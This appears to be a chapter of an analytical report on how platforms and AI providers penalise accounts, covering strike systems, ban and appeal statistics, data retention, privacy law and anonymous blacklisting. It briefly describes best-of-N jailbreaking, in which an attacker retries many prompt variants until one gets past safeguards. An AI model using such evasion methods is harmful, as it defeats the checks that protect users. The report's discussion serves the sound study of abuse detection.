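A company that keeps a record of an account's violations must decide what penalties that record should lead to. Many social media platforms use strikes, which are recorded violations that count towards a later penalty. A strike is meant to be stronger evidence than a flag, because the platform records it only after deciding that the content broke a rule. This section starts with Facebook because its owner, Meta, publishes most of its penalties and a few figures on what users do after a strike.

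### Seven strikes at Facebook

Facebook used to move quickly to long penalties, such as a 30-day block on posting. In 2023, Monika Bickert, Meta's vice president of content policy, announced a milder system in *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had pressed for more proportionate penalties. For most violations, Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024) sets out these steps:

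| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

Meta disables accounts that continue to break the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions.

Bickert argues that the old blocks punished well-meaning people who didn't know what they had done wrong. Her example is someone who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend out to dinner. The blocks also made it harder for Meta to spot patterns of violations, and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. This is probably because a blocked account posts nothing and so collects no new strikes.

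Meta can wait for a seventh strike because it still removes each violating post. Bickert therefore expected the new penalties to make no material difference to the amount of violating content on Facebook. An AI company can wait just as long when its message-level controls reliably block the requests, but not in cases like the dating apps that ran on Claude, whose messages looked harmless one by one.

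### What the 80% figure can show

Meta's main evidence for the reform is that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again in the next 60 days. Bickert concludes that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation.

The figure comes from Meta and doesn't show that the warnings caused the good behaviour, because there is no comparison with similar users who received none. People who rarely break rules will usually go 60 days without doing so, even without a warning. If these users commit violations at random times, at an average of 1.36 a year, the Poisson formula gives a chance of e^(−1.36 × 60/365), or 80%, that a user commits none in 60 days, even if warnings have no effect.

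The 80% may also include people who left Facebook and people whose later violations Meta missed. If Meta used data from before the reform, some of the 80% may have spent half of the 60 days unable to post. Meta could measure the explanation's effect properly by removing violating posts as usual, sending the explanation to a random half of first-time violators, and comparing the two halves.

Even so, the figure is a good argument against harsh early penalties. If four in five people won't offend again soon, whatever the reason, a long block after the first strike mostly punishes people who pose little immediate risk. If everyone had the same one-in-five chance of another strike within 60 days of the last, only about one in 16,000 first-time violators would collect six more at that pace, so anyone who reaches seven strikes is probably unusual in some way.

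But that person may just post a lot, since Facebook counts strikes without adjusting for how much someone posts. At the 0.1% false-positive rate from the worked example, someone who posts 20 harmless items a day would get about seven wrong strikes a year. Meta's actual error rate may be much lower, but repeated errors about one profession or dialect would also cause harmless users to accumulate strikes.

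### Expiry and a second chance

Strikes on Facebook and Instagram expire after one year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025). For most violations, Meta doesn't give a strike if the post is more than 90 days old when Meta removes it. For more severe violations, the limit is four years. Meta may also count several posts as one strike if it removes them together without notifying the user each time. This is fair because the user had no chance to learn from the first removal before posting the rest.

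A patient offender can take advantage of any record that expires, including this one. Someone who posts one violation every two months never has more than six current strikes, so the published steps never stop them from posting.

Users can also erase a first strike by completing a short exercise about the rule they broke. They can do this once in 12 months, but not for the most severe violations. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that over 2.1 million Facebook users and 290,000 Instagram users erased a strike this way in the three months to April 10, 2025. More than 80% of those who started the exercise finished it, but about 30% of the 7.1 million Facebook users who had opened the notice did.

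These figures show that people will take the training, but not whether it prevents further violations. Simply comparing people who took it with those who ignored the offer wouldn't show this either, because people who volunteer for a lesson on the rules are probably more willing to follow them.

Most participants also filled in a survey. Nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35%, or roughly 700,000 people in three months, said Meta had misunderstood their post. Many in the second group may have been mistaken or making excuses. But the notice had let them either appeal or do the exercise to remove the warning, and they chose the exercise, perhaps because it was quicker and more certain to clear their record. Any mistakes Meta made in judging their posts would therefore be missing from its count of successful appeals.

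### When one violation is enough

Under Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025), a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, can end an account. Meta also tries to disable accounts created to get around its restrictions as soon as it finds them. It may act on weaker signals too, such as liking prohibited content or belonging to a group that it removed for severe violations.

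The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent account ban, shows why a strike count needs this exception. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. His account had nearly enough strikes for Meta to remove it automatically. Meta banned him anyway because of the threats, and the Board agreed.

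Meta had already restricted the account ten times, including seven times for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts, so he could keep posting the kind of content that had led to the strikes. The Board suggests that a read-only period would be more likely to change such a user's behaviour. It also criticises Meta for having no option between a permanent ban and the normal strike process when a violation is egregious.

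The case shows the risk of relying on account records to find the most serious abuse. Meta failed to review the threats promptly and found them only after the journalist had twice complained to employees she knew. It acted on several of the violations only during this late review. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, because earlier action would have given him more chances to understand what he was doing wrong.

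The Board also found that Meta's pages contradict each other on whether 30-day posting restrictions follow five strikes or ten. The Board wants companies to publish every strike threshold, including the one for a permanent ban. AI companies have reason to keep classifier thresholds secret, but publishing strike thresholds is less risky because it doesn't reveal which wording will get past the classifier. It does show offenders how many more attempts they can make before a ban, which is dangerous if one successful attempt is enough to cause harm.

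### The European rule on frequent offenders

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must assess each case individually, taking into account the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, their seriousness and, where the platform can tell, the user's intention.

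The rule therefore requires both a count and a rate, which protects heavy users better than Facebook's published steps do. It also covers less than most platforms' own rules, because much abuse is legal or not obviously illegal.

Article 23 covers services that store users' content and make it public, except those run by small firms. Facebook is one of the services covered, and Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) describes it as a "Very Large Online Platform", a category with extra duties. An API normally sends a reply only to the customer who requested it, so the article doesn't seem to require AI companies to suspend API customers. A social network that publishes AI-written posts would itself have to suspend frequent offenders.

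Anthropic says only certain features of its chat service, Claude.ai, fall within the EU Digital Services Act. For those features, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company acts against accounts as well as content.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the total numbers of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals for each half-year on its Transparency Hub. The percentages in this table are calculated from those totals.

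| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate of appeals | Successful appeals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

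The last column is not a false-positive rate, which nobody could calculate without knowing the number of innocent accounts. It also isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in early 2026. Someone who loses a free account may find it easier to open another or switch to a competitor than to appeal.

If the 10.6% appeal success rate applied to all the bans in early 2026, about 1.2 million of them would have been wrong. That estimate is probably much too high, since an innocent person has more reason to appeal than someone who runs many fake accounts. The 42,000 successful appeals probably undercount the wrongful bans. Neither number is a strict limit, because reviewers can reject a justified appeal or give a guilty user a second chance.

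Anthropic could estimate the share of bans that are wrong much better by having people review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If 5% of a sample of 2,000 were wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. The bans may have become less accurate, or the reviewers more careful or more lenient. A change in the reasons for bans could also explain the rise, because a user wrongly taken for a child can prove the mistake more easily than one accused of bad intentions.

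The ban totals don't measure misuse either. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of its Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds being under 18. The totals could therefore count a fifteen-year-old who asked for help with algebra the same as someone who asked for help with fraud. One offender can also account for thousands of bans, as the distillation campaigns and their 24,000 fraudulent accounts show.

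The totals may not all cover the same violations. Anthropic cited only its Usage Policy as grounds for enforcement in the February and August 2025 editions of the Transparency Hub, but also cited its terms of service and supported regions in the January and July 2026 editions. So the nearly eightfold rise in early 2026 could come from more misuse, more users, better detection, more fake accounts or stricter location checks. A breakdown by reason would help a great deal. Anthropic already breaks down its 15,079 child safety reports from early 2026 by how it identified the material.

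Customers who violated Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The article describes the company's S-1, a filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public. The revenue shows that not all of these violators were people with free throwaway accounts. It also gives any AI company a financial reason to enforce its rules slowly, although Anthropic says it expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September.

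### Suspensions made in error

OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake on June 5, 2026. It began investigating at 1:26 p.m. UTC and almost two hours later said an issue had caused the suspensions, according to the status updates collected in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). The affected services included OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the incident as minor, with a duration of 2 hours 42 minutes. OpenAI also had to deal with the affected users' subscriptions and credits. Later that month, a separate error cancelled a small number of subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026).

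A fault like this is relatively easy to correct because it affects many people at once, and the company can restore all their accounts together. When a classifier misclassifies one customer, the company may find out only if that customer appeals and the reviewer notices the mistake.

Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest how much harm a mistaken ban can do, although nobody has verified them and people who did break the rules may also claim innocence. In *Account Deactivated*, a customer reports that OpenAI admitted a mistake and promised to restore the account, but didn't restore it. *False Positive Account Deactivation* says a ban stopped a system used in daily production. In *My account has been deactivated*, a customer reports losing access to about $400 in credit without a warning.

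Bans on whole organisations affect many more people. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* summarises a report by the news site Tom's Hardware about Belo, an Argentine start-up that lost more than 60 Claude accounts. Belo said it had received only a vague notice and a Google Form for appeals. It got its accounts back after about 15 hours. Anthropic also suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, for "suspicious" activity. It reinstated him within hours, after the suspension had attracted public attention that most customers can't count on.

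*Anthropic Bans Entire Organizations Without Warning* (gentic.news, 2026) describes a ban on a 110-person agricultural technology firm, but the article is AI-written and relies on a single Reddit post. These few cases show that organisation-wide suspensions can happen, but not that they happen often. Anthropic now shows users which of their organisations are on hold and lets them request a review.

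### What a lost account costs

Losing a social media account can do serious harm. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its case, many from people who had lost friends, customers or income along with their accounts. Some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and got them banned.

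*7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (ABC7 News, 2025) reports that Meta removed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of a children's gym in Santa Barbara, along with the owner's personal account and an account for his dog. Meta restored them only after the television station intervened.

An API ban may stop an app that depends on the model from working for all its users within seconds, whereas a shop that loses its Instagram page can stay open. But a well-prepared app can switch to another company's model, while the shop can't take its followers to another platform. A ban may therefore interrupt an API customer's service for only an hour if it has a tested backup, but may put it out of business if it has none.

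The harm to other people also changes how much certainty a company needs. In the worked example, a 1% probability of abuse was enough to justify acting against one user if leaving an abuser alone did 99 times as much harm as blocking an innocent person. But if the company can only stop that user by cutting off an app with 5,000 users, 4,999 innocent people lose access even when the suspicion is correct. The ban then does about 50 times as much harm as it prevents, so even certainty would not justify it unless the misuse were far more dangerous.

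Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds, but doesn't say whether it adjusts those thresholds for a customer's size. This is a strong argument for end-user labels.

### Milder penalties for AI accounts

OpenAI already has several steps short of a permanent ban. *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice that gives users a chance to change their behavior. Further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Users can appeal a warning, which lets them get a mistaken one corrected before it contributes to a heavier penalty. OpenAI also uses temporary safety suspensions, which limit access without closing the account.

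A warning is most useful when the account's owner isn't the offender, for example because someone has stolen an API key. OpenAI lists misuse of API keys among its reasons for warnings, and asks people who appeal to give the dates on which they suspect someone else was using the account. But a warning to an offender may only prompt them to try different wording or another account.

Companies don't always warn people first. Anthropic says on one help page that it will warn users before a suspension, but *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* notes that this promise appears in a narrower discussion of illegal content and unfounded reports. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), even people who seek child sexual abuse material from ChatGPT may at first receive a warning or a temporary suspension, and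 repeated violations can lead to permanent removal. Meta, by contrast, can ban someone for a single post of such material. A post has already spread an image, while a refused request produces none, but a first request may still be strong evidence of intent.

The Instagram case suggests that a penalty should restrict the behaviour that led to it. An AI company could slow down an account suspected of spam and block only cybersecurity help for an account suspected of hacking. A customer wrongly suspected of spam would still get answers, only more slowly, and a security researcher mistaken for a hacker could still use the model to write reports. The company would still need to block individual messages when a single answer could do serious harm.

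Even a justified suspension should leave some functions available. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and delete their accounts, and usually to export their data. Administrators of a suspended business account also need to be able to see its usage and switch off its API keys. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes an incident in which a suspension reportedly locked out a company's administrators while its API keys continued to work. If someone had stolen one of those keys, nobody at the company could have switched it off.

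## What account-level monitoring costs in privacy

A provider that judges messages one at a time can discard each prompt after scoring it, but strikes, appeals and checks for returning users all need stored records. To judge an account, the provider has to store a persistent identifier with some history attached, and keep both long enough to compare new requests with old ones. The history can be the full text or only the classifier's results, and how much privacy users lose depends mostly on which one the provider keeps.

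Even the identifier can reveal who a user is. OpenAI suggests a hashed e-mail address as a safety identifier. Hashing hides the address from a casual reader, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. An app developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash.

The harassment studies used Wikipedia and Reddit comments that people had posted for strangers to read, though combining one person's comments can still reveal things that no single comment does. A prompt is more like a private document. It may contain a patient's symptoms, an unreleased product's code or a draft contract, and the secrets often belong to someone other than the user. A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a case file sends a client's information to a company the client has never dealt with.

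In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer. As OpenAI's chief executive, he has a commercial reason to promise confidentiality, but large customers are also concerned about it. Many of the firms described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

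Most of the messages a provider stores will also be harmless. In the worked example, one message in 20,000 was a violation, so a provider that kept every message would hold 19,999 harmless ones for each violation.

### What the providers keep and who can read it

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs.

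Anthropic's data retention terms depend on the model. *Covered Models* lists six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that the company considers riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for these models for 30 days, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The default for older models is less clear, because *API and data retention* calls 30 days the "standard" setting but also says that Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default.

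| Provider | How long it keeps text to look for abuse | Which employees may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default | Reviewers, in some account investigations |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | 30 days | A small approved group, for example after an automated flag |
| Google | 55 days | Authorised staff, after a flag |
| Microsoft | No period given in its abuse-monitoring guide | Authorised staff, if automated review is unavailable or not confident enough |

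Google uses these logs only to enforce its policies and doesn't train models on them. Microsoft requires a manager's approval before an employee can open flagged text. It also uses reviewers in the European Economic Area for customers' resources located in that area. Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. These controls make snooping riskier for employees, but most customers have to trust the company to follow its own rules.

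Anthropic may keep the prompts and replies from a flagged chat much longer, for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven. In the last five of those years, nobody could check a score against the message that produced it.

### When the provider keeps no text

Some customers can get an exemption. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after it has answered a request. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but lets them use features that need storage. OpenAI must approve customers for either option, and they then become responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. Microsoft's version removes human review, which Microsoft warns may make its detection less accurate.

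A provider can't search deleted messages for patterns that only appear across several of them. Anthropic therefore withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models in June 2026. The company predicted the decision would be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

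One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many versions of the same prompt, often hundreds, until one gets past the safeguards. This is a weak argument for keeping text, because a count of blocked requests would reveal many such attacks. Anthropic's other examples, espionage and data extortion, are stronger because the individual steps may look harmless and never trigger a flag.

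The method that weighs flags needs only a running total for each account, so a provider could update that number after each message and then delete the message. For the earlier account with four flags in 200 messages, the provider would store 0.857 instead of 200 prompts and replies. An employee or a thief who saw the number would learn how suspicious the account looked, but nothing about what its owner wrote.

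If a provider keeps only a running score for each account and deletes the messages, it can't rescore old messages when it improves its classifier. It also can't subtract a flag that a customer successfully appeals unless it has kept a list of flags. A dated list reveals more than a score does, and an entry such as "self-harm, March 3" may itself be private medical information.

OpenAI's terms seem to allow such a count. They exclude "customer content" from exempt customers' logs, but the exclusion doesn't mention classifier outputs, which the terms list separately as metadata. This doesn't show that OpenAI keeps a running count for these customers.

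Anthropic's exemption lets it keep flagged messages for up to two years, even under zero data retention. Without the harmless messages around them, innocent professionals are easier to misjudge. Nobody can calculate a flag rate from this record alone either, because that requires the total number of messages.

OpenAI can also withdraw a particular customer's exemption to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep that customer's flagged messages and have employees read them. This limits the loss of privacy to customers under suspicion, but OpenAI has to notify them in advance, which also warns any offenders among them.

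### Leaving the text with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a compromise in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software searches it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's equivalent is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the IT consultancy Convective, describes OpenAI's system. When a classifier or a sampling rule selects an exchange, the system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's cloud storage, where it stays for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record. If the software finds a dangerous pattern, OpenAI sees the pattern's category and severity but none of the text.

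Anthropic's system examines a rolling window of traffic and sends its findings to the customer, whose security team investigates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that these findings, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or replies. This works well when an employee or a thief is misusing a bank's account, because the bank wants to stop them. It would work badly if the customer were the offender, like the studio behind the dating apps, because the offender would receive the alert. Anthropic limits the arrangement to eligible organisations, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

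Software that reads text without letting its operator read it needs special hardware or a lot of trust. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses two techniques. Confidential computing runs a program in part of a chip that the machine's owner can't inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. An update could change what the program reveals, so someone has to check each new version. In an appeal, nobody at OpenAI can read the disputed messages unless the customer chooses to share them.

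Detecting behaviour over time always requires someone to keep some record of it, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in an article by the Chinese trade site 电脑商情在线 (2026). These systems leave the record with the customer. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans don't have that choice, because OpenAI offers zero-retention controls only to eligible business and API customers.

### When people change and records don't

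A student who asks for malware at 19 may be defending hospitals from hackers at 26. Mishra and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper on modelling users that systems should use information about a message's author to interpret the message, not to classify the author as abusive. They worry that a platform could exclude people even from "restorative conversations" because of what they once wrote.

That distinction is hard to maintain. The Greek moderation model judged comments, but it gave each author a personal threshold, which effectively classified the author. GPT-6 Astra also judges requests but applies a stricter standard to accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The distinction still matters for penalties, because a permanent label can block everything a person sends.

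Mishra and colleagues also warn about categories that other people can observe. If users notice that moderators usually rule against someone, they can report that person's harmless comments to get them removed. Strangers can't see the risk score of an API account, so this danger is smaller for AI providers.

The simplest way to protect people who change their behavior is to reduce a flag's weight as it ages. If a flag loses 10% of its weight each day, about 4% is left after 30 days, and deleting it then barely reduces detection. But patient offenders can exploit a short window, so providers can reasonably keep records of suspected weapons work longer than records of spam. Facebook's strikes expire after a year, while Anthropic may keep scores for seven years. A company could also keep old scores to test its classifiers while ignoring them in decisions about accounts.

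A provider could also protect users' privacy by using the record only to choose which ambiguous messages need a closer look, and never to set prices or answer an employer's questions.

People also need an explanation to contest a record. Mishra and colleagues suggest choosing the reason from a fixed list of rules and highlighting the words that broke the rule. They are wary of showing users an acceptable rewording, which can seem paternalistic. An AI provider has a stronger reason for caution, since the rewording might show an offender how to get past the classifier. A fixed list avoids this problem, but a provider that has kept only scores has no words to highlight.

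### European rules on profiling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their behaviour or reliability. A risk score for an individual's account fits that definition well, but a score for a company's account may not, because the law protects only people.

Under the GDPR, profiling is legal if the company has a valid reason for it, keeps no more data than it needs, and deletes the data when that need ends. Article 22 adds a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention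 and contest the decision.

Losing a free chatbot account might not be significant enough to trigger Article 22, but a freelance programmer who loses the tool they work with has a much better case. Three judgments suggest how courts might treat such a ban:

- **Scores can count as decisions.** In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for banks. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. Microsoft's abuse scores for end users could fall under this rule if developers block people mainly because of them.
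- **Human review has to be real.** Also in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that the human involvement was hardly more than symbolic. An employee who approves every ban the software proposes probably wouldn't satisfy it either.
- **Secrecy has limits.** In a 2025 case about the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an understandable account of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to a court or regulator, which weighs the two interests. An AI provider could probably keep its exact threshold secret but not refuse all explanation.

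Leaving the text with the customer protects privacy but complicates the right to human review. If nobody at the provider can read the messages, the customer's staff have to do the review, and they would need the power to get a wrong decision reversed.

### Demands from courts and police

A company that stores text to catch abuse may have to hand it over for another purpose, and a court can override a promise to delete it after 30 days. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API customers and most ChatGPT users, and lasted until September. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

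Police can also use stored records to identify an unknown person. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on a US warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from two prompts, which the suspect in a child exploitation case had mentioned to an undercover agent. Few people would object to the search in this case, but the prompts were harmless, which shows that a stored message doesn't have to be incriminating to identify its author.

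US law generally requires a warrant for the contents of stored messages, but only a subpoena for basic account details such as a name. It isn't clear which rule would apply to a classifier's score. If courts treated scores as account data, investigators could learn that software had marked someone as a possible terrorist more easily than they could read what the person wrote.

Providers can't hand over text they don't have or can't decrypt. But under the new customer-storage systems, investigators can send their demand to the customer instead. An end user of a company's app gains little from customer storage if the company hands over the records without contesting the demand.

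### Clio and the view from a distance

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a short description of each group that leaves out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users, and another check looks for any remaining private information. An analyst might see what share of conversations concern debugging websites without reading any of them. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

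This can reveal coordinated misuse. Clio found a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Investigators had to do something similar for the dating apps and the fake French newsrooms.

To stop such a network, however, Anthropic has to trace the group back to its accounts, which then lose their privacy. For safety investigations, Anthropic ran Clio on part of its API traffic and restricted the results to authorised staff. It left out some customers with zero-retention agreements, so Clio, like other searches of stored text, cannot detect misuse by those customers.

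Clio's protection depends on a model correctly recognising private details, which it may sometimes fail to do. *Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, describes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the results. This guarantee is stronger, but it would hide a lone offender by design, as does Clio's minimum group size. Both systems are much better suited to detecting large campaigns than a single dangerous person.

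### Blocking someone without knowing who they are

Cryptography can make a ban follow a person whom the service can't identify. Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007) designed such a scheme in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*. An AI provider could use it like this:

1. **Enrolment.** A user shows an identity document to an issuer, which gives each person only one credential. The user's device picks a secret number x, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
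2. **A ticket for each session.** The device picks a random label, from which both sides calculate a number b. The device sends the label and t = bˣ, which together form the ticket.
3. **Blocking.** If the user breaks a rule during the session, the provider adds that session's ticket to a public block list.
4. **Returning.** At the next session, the device proves that its x carries the issuer's signature, that x produced the new ticket, and that x did not produce any ticket on the list.

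The device makes these claims with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that they are true without revealing x.

For example, suppose x is 7 and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. In the first session b is 2, and 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13, so the device sends 13. In the second session b is 3, and 3⁷ = 2,187 leaves 2, so it sends 2. The provider sees no sign that the two numbers came from the same person. With a modulus as small as 23, the provider could link them by trying every possible x. That should be infeasible with the much larger numbers in real systems, although a future quantum computer might be able to link old tickets.

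If the provider blocks the first ticket, a user's device must calculate 2ˣ on the next visit, divide it by 13, and raise the result to a random power that it keeps secret. The blocked user gets 13/13 = 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so the provider refuses access. For an innocent user whose x is 5, 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. Then 9/13 is 6, because 6 × 13 = 78 also leaves 9. If the random power is 3, the device calculates 6³ = 216, which leaves 9, and sends 9. The provider lets the user in because the result isn't 1. The random power stops the provider from working back to x.

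The provider sees what happens in each session but can't tell who is responsible or which sessions belong to the same person. The issuer knows only who has enrolled. Deleting a ticket from the list lifts the ban, so a ban can expire without anyone learning who was banned. A later scheme, BLACR (Au, Kapadia and Susilo, 2012), allows account-level aggregation without an identifiable account by letting a service score each ticket and refuse people whose total is too bad.

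In the original scheme, the time needed to check a user grows in proportion to the length of the list, which is a serious problem for a provider that bans millions of accounts. SNARKBlock (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2022) greatly reduces the provider's share of that work. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. A payment card, an internet address or the prompt itself can identify the user. An offender could still enrol again with stolen or borrowed identity documents. An app would also have to pass its end users' proofs on to the provider.

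The scheme also prevents investigators from linking sessions to one another. It can count violations that a classifier has recognised, but it can't reveal that one customer ran thousands of friendly dating profiles. It works much better against a lone offender who returns after a ban, because a second account wouldn't help them evade it. But if that person were planning violence, the provider would have no name to give the police.

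OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft mention no such scheme in their monitoring terms, and no AI provider is known to block offenders this way. Apple uses a related idea in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features. Each request carries a single-use token that proves it is authorised without tying it to a particular user. The tokens let Apple reject unauthorised requests, but they don't let it count an anonymous user's violations.
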